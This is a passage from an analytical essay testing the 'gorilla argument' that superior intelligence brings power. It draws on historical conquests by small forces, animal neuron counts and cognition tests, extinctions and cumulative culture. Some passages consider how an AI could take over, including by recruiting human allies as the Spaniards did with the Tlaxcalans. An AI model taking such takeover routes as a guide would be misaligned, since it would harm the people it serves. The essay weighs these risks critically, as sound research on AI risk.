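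Many able people may simply not want power. A Science Norway article about the Swedish executives suggests that some of the cleverest workers think the pressure and uncertainty of running a company are not worth the money. Adams and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because a third of the men with better traits than the median large-company executive had gone into management. Not wanting power is a more convincing explanation for why mathematicians don't rule countries. Grace observes that trying to take over the universe would be a ridiculous way to pursue almost any human goal, such as finding romance. But she thinks this is partly because it would take so many resources and be so difficult. If intelligence made it much easier, a mind with the same modest goals might be more tempted to try.

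These replies weaken the human evidence against the gorilla argument, but they do not make that evidence support it. They explain why intelligence might bring great power in other circumstances even though it does not among humans. We would still need evidence that those circumstances exist. People also gain power for reasons unrelated to ability, and less able people routinely direct more able ones.

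### Conquests without an intelligence gap

Most differences in power between people may come from things other than small differences in intelligence. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo collected three extreme cases in his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. In each, a few hundred to about a thousand Europeans defeated a much larger power within a few years. There is no good reason to think the Europeans were more intelligent than the people they defeated.

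Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and faced an empire of several million people. The Spaniards had steel swords, armour, horses, some guns and decades of experience of conquest in the Caribbean. But in 1520 the Aztecs drove them out of the capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of them. The survivors took refuge with the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs. Smallpox then swept through the capital and killed the new emperor. When Cortés besieged the city in 1521, he had at most about a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), attributes the conquest mostly to disease, divisions among the native peoples and steel weapons.

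In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca with 168 men. Pizarro knew what Cortés had done in Mexico, while Atahualpa had probably never heard of it. The Spaniards ambushed Atahualpa when he came to meet them with thousands of attendants, most of them unarmed. He had just won a civil war against his half-brother. The war followed the death of their father, possibly from a European disease that had arrived ahead of the Spaniards, although historians dispute this. Peoples who resented Inca rule then helped Pizarro. But an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

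The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque is the most useful of the three cases, because disease didn't give him the same advantage. People in Asia had long been exposed to most of the same diseases as Europeans. He took Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 with around 1,200 men, and Hormuz in 1515. His ships and their guns gave him an advantage, but he also had local help, including from Timoji, a privateer who encouraged him to attack Goa. All three cities were ports, which are much easier to hold from the sea than an inland empire. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans in this period had no general military superiority over the great Asian powers. They succeeded partly because they found local allies and because those powers cared more about land than the sea.

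Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes take over a large region with only somewhat better technology and strategy than its opponents. After readers argued that he had underrated disease, he added that this may be true only in times of chaos and disruption. With that qualification, his conclusion seems reasonable. The cases are good evidence against the idea that numbers and local knowledge always protect the larger side. They also show that an invader can draw much of its strength from the people it invades. The Tlaxcalans thought they were fighting their own war, and an AI might find human allies with similar motives.

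But the winners in these cases weren't more intelligent, so the cases don't show that intelligence brings power. If anything, they show that a large gap in power can arise without a gap in intelligence, from differences in what each society had already learned and from which societies happened to be divided or ill at the time. An AI would need some equivalent of ships, steel and allies, and we can't assume that intelligence would be enough to get them.

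Kokotajlo also chose cases where the invaders won. Albuquerque attacked Aden in 1513 and failed. The Mapuche of southern Chile killed the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia in 1553 and stayed independent for centuries. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men and much the same weapons as Cortés. Only four of them are known to have returned to Spanish territory.

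## What differences in intelligence have meant between species

Humans and gorillas have different kinds of brain, so the animal record is a better place to look for the effects of a large intelligence gap than the case of Cortés and the Aztecs, who had the same kind. If humans control other species because of how humans think, and this reflects a general rule, more intelligent species should usually have power over less intelligent ones.

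### Brain size and neuron counts

Brain size alone is a poor measure of a species' abilities. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's, and a fin whale's nearly five times as much. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, prefer to count the neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, which handles much of perception and planning. They grind the tissue into an even suspension, stain the cell nuclei and count a sample under a microscope. The table gives some of their figures.

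| | Brain mass (grams) | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Fin whale | 7,100 | 5.2 billion (predicted) |
| African elephant | 4,420 | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 billion |
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 billion |
| Giraffe | 700 | 1.7 billion |
| Gorilla | 574 | 8 to 9 billion (estimated) |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6 to 7 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.7 billion |

On this measure humans come first, with about twice as many cortical neurons as a gorilla. Primates rank high because their neurons are tightly packed. A giraffe's brain is more than seven times as heavy as a rhesus monkey's but has no more cortical neurons. An elephant has more neurons in total than a human, 257 billion against 86 billion, but Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found that 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, where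 they may help to control the trunk.

Whales are harder to place because researchers disagree about their neuron counts. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) estimated that ten long-finned pilot whales had an average of 37.2 billion cortical neurons, about twice the human figure. They counted the neurons in small areas of thin cortical slices and scaled up. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think that studies of this kind have sampled too little tissue. An earlier team that used the same method on minke whales counted at most 215 neurons per brain and estimated a total of 12.8 billion, four times the figure Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give. The lower figure comes from half the brain of one whale, but it is the more believable of the two because it fits the pattern in related animals such as giraffes and pigs.

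If the high count for pilot whales is right, an animal can have twice our cortical neurons and no power over us. Even if it is wrong, neuron counts leave a lot unexplained. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, gives the ranges of cortical neuron counts that three studies found among people: 10 to 25 billion, 14.7 to 32 billion, and 7.2 to 14.4 billion. Within each study, some people had about twice as many as others, as large a gap as that between an average human and a gorilla. Measurement error may account for some of this spread. But the people at the bottom of the third range could presumably talk and handle money, even though they had barely more cortical neurons than a chimpanzee.

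The human brain also doesn't seem to contain a new kind of part. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, it follows the same rules of proportion as other primate brains and is remarkable only for its total number of neurons. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that humans and other great apes have the same cortical layers and the same proportions of different cell types. This evidence suggests that our brain is a larger version of an ape's, which makes it surprising that our achievements differ so much from theirs.

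### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

Behavioural tests compare minds more directly. The best-known comparison is *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007), which tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on the same 16 tasks. The children could talk but were years away from school. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days.

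Half of the test concerned the physical world. Participants had to follow a reward as the experimenter moved it between cups, choose the larger of two amounts, or work out from a rattle which cup was full. The other half concerned other minds. Participants had to copy a solution they had just watched, use a pointing finger to find food, or guess what someone was trying and failing to do. The table shows the share of correct responses.

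| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All physical tasks** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Reading attention and aims | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| **All social tasks** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |

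The children did only as well as the chimpanzees on physical problems, even though a child's brain at that age is already more than twice as heavy as a chimpanzee's. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead on these problems too. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with each other, and that children use these skills to learn the rest of what their society knows.

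Chimpanzees were far better than children at using a stick to reach a reward (74% against 23%), while children were better at the three causal tasks that required them to think before acting. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The social result also depends heavily on learning by watching, which counts for a third of the social score but had only three trials. Without it, the children's lead shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20.

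Critics doubt that the test was fair to the apes. In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) list nine studies of this type, including this one, and complain that none matched apes and children in surroundings, upbringing, recruitment or procedure. Unlike most of the apes, the children had spent their lives among people who point at things. In an earlier study, two apes raised among people used pointing about as well as the children did. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of this complaint. Their apes were bolder than the children in a separate test of temperament, and boldness was unrelated to the social scores, so fear of the experimenter is unlikely to explain the apes' results. But this doesn't address the difference in upbringing, or the fact that the apes had to learn from a member of another species.

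Newer work suggests that the apes failed some tests because they weren't paying attention. In *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026) tested nine chimpanzees, which followed a pointing finger to hidden food when the experimenter also called their names and made chimpanzee food noises, but failed without the sounds. Other disputes about what apes understand remain open. In *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, Tauzin (2025) rejects a claim that bonobos point more often for people who don't know where the food is, and that they do so because they understand what those people know. He thinks habits learned earlier in the experiment could explain the pointing.

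Bonobos performed similarly to chimpanzees, but some animals that were expected to do worse than apes also did about as well on many of the tasks. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons, whose brains are much smaller than an ape's. The chimpanzees beat the macaques only on spatial problems and tool use, and on none of the social tasks. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted the tasks for eight hand-raised ravens and found that the young birds did about as well as adult apes on everything except the spatial tasks. According to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, 37 parrots often did no better than chance but still matched the chimpanzees on the social tasks.

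The test is probably too blunt to separate ravens from apes, so their similar scores don't prove that they are equally clever. Animals that were often guessing could equal a chimpanzee's social score. Schmitt and colleagues also point out that the test's designers were looking for human skills, so it may miss what other species do well. The test doesn't provide a ranking of species by intelligence that could be compared with their power. There is stronger evidence that human children are unusually good at learning from others, although the size of their lead is uncertain.

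### What happened to the other apes

The gorilla argument's claim that gorillas depend on us is well supported. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the standard list of threatened species, classes every great ape species except humans as endangered or critically endangered. Samantha Strindberg and colleagues (2018) estimated that about 360,000 western lowland gorillas were left in 2013, and that their number was falling by 2.7% a year, a rate that would halve it every 25 years. There are only about a thousand mountain gorillas, though their number has been rising under close protection. The rarest great ape is the Tapanuli orangutan of Sumatra, with fewer than 800 left.

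People kill apes for meat and clear their forests for timber, mines and plantations. Maria Voigt and colleagues (2018) estimated that Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015, many of them in areas that were still forested, which suggests hunting and other killing. Viruses, which have no intelligence, also affect whether apes survive. Magdalena Bermejo and colleagues (2006) estimated that an Ebola outbreak killed about 5,000 gorillas in one part of the Republic of Congo.

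A species' fate can be in human hands in different ways. Farmers have full control over cattle and chickens, because they decide where the animals live, which of them breed and when they die. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues (2018) estimated that livestock make up about 60% of the total weight of the world's mammals, humans 36% and all wild mammals only 4%. When a company turns an orangutan's forest into an oil-palm plantation, it wants the land, and the orangutan's death is a side effect. We have largely left many other species alone, such as most rainforest beetles and most worms on the deep-sea floor, either because we want nothing they have or because we have hardly noticed them.

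Humans control the few gorillas in zoos, harm others unintentionally through logging, and rarely meet some groups in remote forest. MIRI's comparison of humanity with crabgrass on a building site is about unintended harm, which requires much less of the stronger side than control does. A builder doesn't need to understand, predict or manage crabgrass to destroy it.

### Extinctions before history

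Humans were probably driving other species extinct long before they had cities or writing. In *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, Christopher Sandom and colleagues (2014) counted 177 species of large mammals that died out between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. The Americas, where people arrived late, lost the most species, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and sabre-toothed cats, while sub-Saharan Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans, lost relatively few.

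The climate also changed greatly in this period, so the two causes are hard to separate. Caribbean ground sloths are evidence for a human role, because they survived the end of the ice age, outlived their mainland relatives by thousands of years, and disappeared around the time people reached the islands. Many of the lost species had also survived earlier swings between cold and warm periods. But Donald Grayson and David Meltzer (2003) pointed out that archaeologists have found very few places in North America where people clearly killed the extinct animals, and nearly all of those involve mammoths or mastodons. Mathew Stewart and colleagues (2021) found that the decline of North America's large animals followed changes in temperature, with no link to the growth of the human population. The worldwide pattern still makes it very likely that people played a large part, although how much they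 contributed in North America is unsettled.

New Zealand is a clearer case, because people arrived only around 1300 and the climate was fairly stable. Richard Holdaway and colleagues (2014) concluded that the moa, large flightless birds, were gone within about 150 years, when the country probably had no more than 2,500 people. The settlers wiped them out by hunting them and taking their eggs, without needing metal, guns or any wish to exterminate them.

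But an invader can wipe out other species without being more intelligent than they are. The brown tree snake reached Guam by accident in the 1940s and eliminated most of the island's forest birds. Ben Scheele and colleagues (2019) estimated that a disease caused by chytrid fungi had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of which are probably extinct. In both cases the victims had never met anything like the newcomer and had no defence against it. The same was true of moa when humans arrived. Unlike tree snakes, though, humans have wiped out other species on nearly every continent, in deserts, forests and tundra, using methods they invented as they went.

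### Why the Neanderthals vanished

Neanderthals are the closest example we have of a rival species with a mind similar to ours. Their brains were about as large as ours, they made tools and used fire, and they had lived in Europe for hundreds of thousands of years. Tom Higham and colleagues (2014) dated their disappearance to about 40,000 years ago, after they overlapped with modern humans in Europe for 2,600 to 5,400 years.

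The disappearance of the Neanderthals doesn't clearly support the gorilla argument, because modern humans may not have been more intelligent. Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks (2014) reviewed the archaeological evidence on areas such as hunting, weapons and the use of symbols, and found that it did not support the claim that Neanderthals were inferior. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2019) simulated small Neanderthal populations and found that inbreeding, bad luck and difficulty finding mates could have been enough to end them, even if they had been identical to modern humans and had faced no competition. In Axel Timmermann's (2020) model, however, Neanderthals disappeared at the right time only if modern humans were considerably better at getting food. Some Neanderthals also interbred with modern humans, and people whose ancestors come from outside Africa get roughly 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals.

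Modern humans lived in what is now Israel about 100,000 years ago, but they seem to have disappeared from the area, and Neanderthals lived there afterwards. If modern humans did have better minds than Neanderthals, it took them a long time to benefit from the difference.

So the Neanderthals' disappearance provides little support for the idea that intelligence decides such contests. But it suggests that even a small gap can be dangerous. If competition was the cause, a modest advantage in getting food, kept up for a few thousand years, was enough to replace a species that was nearly our equal.

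### Mice, gnats and rats

A more intelligent species does not always control a less intelligent one. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Grace makes the same point with elephants, which do not rule gnats and have no obvious advantage over them in controlling the environment.

A defender might answer that these animals have no reason to fight. An elephant has nothing to gain from ruling gnats, so we can't tell whether it could. This works for gnats, but less well when the smarter animal has something to gain, as chimpanzees do from hunting red colobus monkeys. Jeremiah Lwanga and colleagues (2011) found that the colobus population at Ngogo in Uganda had fallen by nearly 90% in about thirty years, mainly because chimpanzees were eating them. That is real power over another species, but it is local, and lions and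 tree snakes can do as much. The chimpanzees also seem to have used this power badly, since they now have far fewer monkeys to hunt.

Humans do far better than chimpanzees, but our control over other species also has gaps. Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues (2022) estimated that there are 20 quadrillion ants, about 2.5 million for each person. Rats live in most of our cities despite centuries of traps and poison. The parasites that cause malaria still kill around 600,000 people a year. With enough effort, people can eradicate a species, as we did with smallpox, or remove one from a particular place, as when helicopters dropped poisoned bait to clear the rats from the island of South Georgia. But nobody knows how to get rid of the rats in a large city, where they eat our rubbish and live in our drains.

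Size and breeding speed explain much of this. A female gorilla has one infant about every four years, and a gorilla population under good conditions might grow by 3% or 4% a year. It shrinks if hunters kill a few per cent more than usual each year. A female rat can have several litters a year with about eight young in each, so the survivors of a poisoning campaign soon replace the dead. Gorillas are also large, easy to find and confined to a few forests, and being more intelligent than rats does not protect them.

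Gorillas and rats are therefore both plausible stand-ins for humanity in its dealings with a superintelligence. Like gorillas, people are large and breed slowly. But there are over eight billion of us, spread across every continent, and like rats we would live throughout the system that the stronger party depends on, at least at first. We can also organise, which neither animal can. But rats survive partly because we don't care enough to commit the resources needed to remove them, and we can't rely on a superintelligence caring as little about removing us.

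### A steady rise or a threshold

The simple rule fails, but two weaker versions might hold. In the first, power rises steadily with intelligence, other things being equal. Differences in size, numbers and breeding speed obscure the relationship among animals, and humans stand out because they are so much more intelligent. The neuron counts fit this version, since human brains look like enlarged ape brains with no new parts.

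In the second, intelligence brings little power over other species until it passes a threshold, and only one living species has passed it. This explains the mice and the gnats better. Chimpanzees don't seem to have noticeably more control over their surroundings than monkeys, or monkeys more than mice, though we would expect both if power rose steadily with intelligence. All of them live off what they find, and a chimpanzee's best tools are sticks and stones.

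Vinding holds a version of the threshold view. He identifies two things that humans have and chimpanzees lack entirely, language that can express abstract ideas and technology that each generation improves. He calls going from none to some a "zero-to-one" step and argues that nobody can take it twice. A superintelligence might have better physics than ours, but the improvement would be smaller than the step from no physics to physics. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem unable to think abstractly at all. Because humans can think abstractly, the gap between us and a superior machine would not be like the gap between goldfish and us.

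Hanson may well be right about understanding, but people can understand a stronger opponent and still be unable to resist it. Stockfish's programmers know how it works and would lose every game against it. A superintelligence could also be dangerous without crossing a new threshold. MIRI's modern and medieval armies are both on the human side of Vinding's threshold, as were the Spaniards and the Incas.

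Vinding's argument damages the analogy itself. If the difference between gorillas and humans is that we crossed a threshold, then a "comparable gap" above us would have to include another threshold, and we have no evidence that another exists. Defenders of the analogy can reply that we might not be able to recognize a threshold before crossing it, since no chimpanzee could have named language as the thing it lacked. One candidate is the ability of AI systems to copy what one of them has learned to all the others, whereas people have to teach each skill afresh to every child. But this is only a guess until we have seen what effect such copying has.

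The timing also complicates the threshold view. People with brains like ours have existed for perhaps 300,000 years, and for most of that time they were rare and lived by hunting and gathering. Having such a brain was not enough by itself, which is why many people credit accumulated culture instead.

### What one case can show

Only humans have built cities or a worldwide economy. This single case is enough to show that a species can come to dominate stronger, faster and more numerous animals, and that this can happen without the other species noticing or being able to prevent it.

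Comparing species can't tell us which of our traits made humans so powerful. Humans have large brains, but also free hands, voices that can make many distinct sounds, long childhoods, cooked food, large groups of cooperating strangers and a life on dry land, where we can light fires. Whales may lack such power because they are less intelligent than we are or because they have flippers instead of hands. To separate these causes, we would need species with some of the traits but not the others, such as an animal with human intelligence and no hands, which we don't have.

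The extinctions that followed the arrival of humans in Australia, the Americas and New Zealand were similar enough to show what tends to happen when humans arrive. But the people who arrived had the same brains, hands and voices every time, so comparing these cases cannot show which of those traits mattered.

Our own success is also subject to a selection effect. Only a species with language and spare time can ask why it came to dominate the others, so whoever asks will probably belong to a dominant species. We would be asking even if intelligence like ours led to dominance only once in a thousand times. We therefore can't infer from our own case how reliably intelligence leads to dominance, and Neanderthals died out despite having many of the same abilities.

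We also can't infer from the human case alone how much power a more intelligent machine would have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monkey scores 3 for intelligence, a chimpanzee 5 and a human 10, and that humans have 100 units of power while the other two have roughly none. These figures fit a threshold somewhere between 5 and 10, above which power stays at 100. They also fit a smooth curve on which power is 100 × (score/10)^10, because it gives the chimpanzee only 0.1 units and the monkey far less. A machine that scores 20 would have 100 units of power under the threshold, the same as humans, but about 102,000 on the curve. We could not determine which is right by observing monkeys, chimpanzees or humans at these scores.

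## Whether human power comes from individual minds or from accumulated culture

Human brains changed very little while people went from stone tools to computers, so most of the power people gained must have come from something else. The usual explanation is cumulative culture, in which each generation improves the knowledge and techniques it inherits, eventually beyond what any one person could invent.

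Chapman uses this history against the gorilla argument. He says that powerful technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and that an increase in intelligence almost certainly didn't cause the industrial revolution. He also claims that for a long time humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. That may be true of the earliest modern humans, but chimpanzees have never left Africa, while *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) reports that people had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago.

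### How culture accumulates

Boyd and colleagues think that even these early travellers owed their success to culture. They disagree with psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who think humans spread so widely because they can reason out new tools and traps on the spot. Boyd and colleagues accept that the average person is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and working out causes, but they think nobody is clever enough to figure out alone how to live in even one difficult place.

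Their main example is the Central Inuit of the Canadian Arctic. To survive a winter there, you have to know that caribou skins taken in autumn make the warmest parkas. You also have to know how to sew waterproof boots, find the holes in the ice where seals come up to breathe, and burn seal fat in a stone lamp, because there are no trees for fuel. Hunting caribou requires a powerful bow, but the only materials are driftwood, horn and antler, so the Inuit made short bows and strengthened them by lashing a web of sinew to the back.

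No single person had to invent all this. Someone with a decent bow can try small changes and keep the ones that help, and their children start from the improved bow. People can even make progress without knowing why something works. If your uncle's bow shoots further than yours, you can copy everything about it, including the sinew that makes the difference.

Accidents help too. In 1824 a Greenland hunter called Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak, which kept veering off course when he put down his paddle. He fixed a wooden plate to the stern, like a ship's rudder, but it worked badly. Younger hunters made even cruder copies and hid them under the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates turned out to keep the kayak steady enough to shoot from.

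But copying alone doesn't make a group more capable. Boyd and colleagues compare it to cheating on a test, which saves effort but adds no new answers. In the simplest mathematical models, copiers become more common until copying works no better than learning for oneself, and the group ends up no better adapted than one in which nobody copies. The group gains only if copying also helps it produce new knowledge, for example by letting people build on earlier improvements. Cumulative culture therefore needs people to make discoveries, though each one can be very small.

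### Stranded explorers

The fate of Sir John Franklin's expedition suggests that intelligence and good equipment are not enough to survive in an unfamiliar place. Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, set out in 1845 with two ships and three years' food to find the North-West Passage. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and when food ran short the men tried to walk out. All 129 died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where Inuit had raised families for at least 700 years, as Boyd notes in *Culture*, a blog post for the Leakey Foundation. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the local Inuit how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived and completed the passage.

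Other factors could also explain the difference. Amundsen had a party of seven, and the Central Inuit lived in small groups, so Franklin's larger party might have gone hungry even with Inuit skills. Lead from their tinned food may also have weakened Franklin's men.

The Australian case in Henrich and McElreath's *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* is harder to explain by numbers. Robert Burke and William Wills set out in 1860, crossed the continent, and then ran out of supplies in the desert. The three men left in their party were sometimes given fish by local people, but they never worked out how to catch any. They made bread from the spores of a fern called nardoo, as the local people did, without knowing that nardoo is toxic unless it is processed properly. Burke and Wills died, and the third man, John King, survived because the Yantruwanta took him in.

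Both cases show that human intelligence can't quickly replace local knowledge. They are weaker evidence about a mind that thinks much faster than ours, although such a mind would still have to find out that nardoo was poisonous.

People can also stay where they are and lose part of their culture. According to Boyd and colleagues, an epidemic in the 1820s seems to have killed the older, more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit in north-west Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the group had no kayaks, bows or fish spears. They remembered that these things existed but couldn't make them, and their population fell. When other Inuit arrived from Baffin Island in about 1862 and showed them how, they adopted the tools at once and their numbers grew again, though their brains had presumably been the same throughout.

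### The dispute over Tasmania

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) argues that a similar loss happened slowly to a whole society. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. People on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and fishing spears. The Rocky Cape site in Tasmania had one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen 4,000 years ago, and none from about 3,500 years ago.

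Henrich did not think the Tasmanians were less intelligent, a point that *Model 9*, an online tutorial on his work, also makes. He thought they had too few people to learn from. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group, and the group's average skill z changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

N is the number of people who learn from each other. α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, so it is large for crafts that are hard to learn. β measures how much the copies vary. Because they vary, a lucky or gifted learner occasionally does better than the teacher, and a larger group has more such learners.

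Suppose β is 1 and a craft is hard to copy, with α at 7. In a group of 4,000 people, average skill rises by about 1.9 per generation. In a group of 400, it falls by about 0.4, and people may eventually give up the craft. An easier craft, with α at 3, would keep improving in both groups. This could explain why the Tasmanians lost some skills but kept or improved simpler ones.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the history. They say that bone points are the only tool we know the Tasmanians stopped making. These were easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough, and the Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder. Henrich himself wrote that the Tasmanians had "lost, or never developed" the missing tools. He also mentioned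 a suggestion that they had never fished and that the fish bones at early sites came from seals' stomachs.

Vaesen and colleagues also found eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause of complex technology, and six of them found that population size had no effect. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that some of these studies counted the wrong people, because a small group in close contact with its neighbours can learn from all of them. They cite laboratory experiments in which larger groups built up more skill. But they left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, and said that little in the theory depended on it.

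The experimental results are also mixed. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, a 2019 study, people made paper planes after learning from earlier participants. The planes flew further over the generations when each person learned from one predecessor, but not when they learned from two or four, perhaps because they had too much to remember. Whether larger groups accumulate more culture is therefore unsettled. Tasmania is weak evidence that culture can decay, and the Polar Inuit are a better example of it.

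### A stone-age genius and the Manhattan Project

Grace imagines Alice, a genius in the stone age, and Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks brought to him from across the oceans. Much of Bob's power came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Bob also benefits from banks, instant messages and millions of people who coordinate with each other. Grace concludes that human-level intelligence without a society achieves almost nothing, perhaps "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

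Grace uses the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to separate what a person can do from what a society can do. Even with John von Neumann, a mathematician of legendary intelligence, the project took about a hundred thousand people several years. She thinks people confuse the two when they expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to invent weapons better than ours. In her view, they should compare the AI with a hundred thousand people.

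The comparison is a little unfair to the AI, because most of those workers built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. The scientists and engineers who did most of the thinking numbered in the thousands. An AI that could do the work of ten thousand researchers might replace those scientists and engineers, but it would still need someone to build the plants.

Since people share the same technology, someone who is twice as clever as everyone else gets only a larger share of it. Grace expects moderately superhuman AI systems to be in a similar position, adding to common knowledge instead of a private stock. This is a good reason to doubt that one such system could suddenly overpower humanity, but a much weaker reason to doubt that many of them could.

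### Why culture needs a suitable mind

Alice and Bob have the same kind of brain, so comparing them shows only what culture adds. To see what the brain adds, we would have to give the same culture to an animal with a different kind of brain. Keith and Catherine Hayes tried this in the late 1940s by raising a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, much as they would have raised a child. Viki learned to say about four words. She was surrounded by much of the culture that makes Bob powerful, but she couldn't absorb it.

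Human power depends on both brains and culture, so there is no general answer to which matters more, just as there is none to whether a field's length or width contributes more to its area. But a difference in power between two particular groups can have one main cause. People today are more powerful than people 50,000 years ago mainly because of culture. People are more powerful than chimpanzees because chimpanzees can't build up culture as we do, at least partly because of how their minds work.

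Other evidence connects culture with cognition. Henrich and McElreath report that primates with larger brains for their body size tend to be better at learning from each other, inventing things, and using tools. In the tests on children and apes, children's largest lead was in learning by watching. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* argues that print and language are useless without individuals who can observe the world and come up with new ideas, because otherwise there would be nothing worth copying.

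This reply preserves the first premise of the gorilla argument, that humans control other species mainly because of their cognitive abilities, but changes its meaning. The most important ability may be learning accurately from others, followed by solving problems alone. People often use their culture's solutions without understanding them. Boyd and colleagues describe food taboos in Fiji that keep pregnant women from eating fish likely to contain toxins, although the women give quite different explanations for the rules. Modern technology depends much more on deliberate reasoning. Nobody could have built an atomic bomb by copying a successful neighbour and changing a few details, so the evidence from hunter-gatherers probably understates how much reasoning matters today.

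### Culture in other animals

In 2011, Boyd and colleagues wrote that there was no convincing example of other animals gradually building up behaviour too complex for one individual to learn alone. Two experiments published in March 2024 suggest that the gap between humans and other animals is smaller than it seemed then.

Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a box that released food. To open it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in a hole in the drawer, and push the drawer back. None of them did this in three months with the box and plenty of balls. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of the two groups. Fourteen others learned the skill, each after watching a skilled chimpanzee at least nine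 times.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, ran a similar experiment with bees. To open a box containing sugar solution, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, before it could push a red tab. Bees in three colonies failed to open the box in 12 or 24 days, but 5 of 15 bees learned to open it from a trained bee.

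These results show that animals can learn from others what they seem unable to discover alone. But people invented both solutions and trained the first animals to use them. Neither experiment showed chimpanzees or bees improving on a solution and passing the improved version on, which is what makes culture cumulative. Still, the 2025 study *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees reveals developmental pathways* suggests that the main differences between humans and other primates may be how accurately they copy, and how often and how fast they invent and spread new behaviour. If so, human culture greatly extends something other animals also have.

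### A step that happens only once

Vinding's objection that the step from apes to humans cannot happen twice depends on a sharp difference between having cumulative culture and having none. He points to the growth of science, the step from no memory outside the brain to libraries and hard disks, and the step from harvesting no energy outside the body to harvesting hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. Even in science, he expects much of what remains to be refinement. For example, we already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a superintelligence could only make those predictions slightly better.

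He also points out that this leap happened between early humans and people today, as language and technology improved each other, rather than when our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. He therefore thinks it would be a mistake to expect a similar leap from improving a single artificial mind.

The point about timing is a good one, but a large increase in something we already have can matter as much as getting it in the first place. All the human bodies on Earth run on roughly 0.8 trillion watts, and the world's machines, heating and lighting use about 20 trillion, or 25 times as much. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries nearly nine thousand times as much power as those 20 trillion watts. A civilisation that captured even 1% of it would multiply our energy supply by almost ninety, a larger factor than the one between us and people who relied on their own muscles. Such an increase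 could decide a conflict, even though Vinding would call it merely quantitative. Planetary motion is also a favourable example for him because we already understand it almost completely. We understand ageing and the brain much less well.

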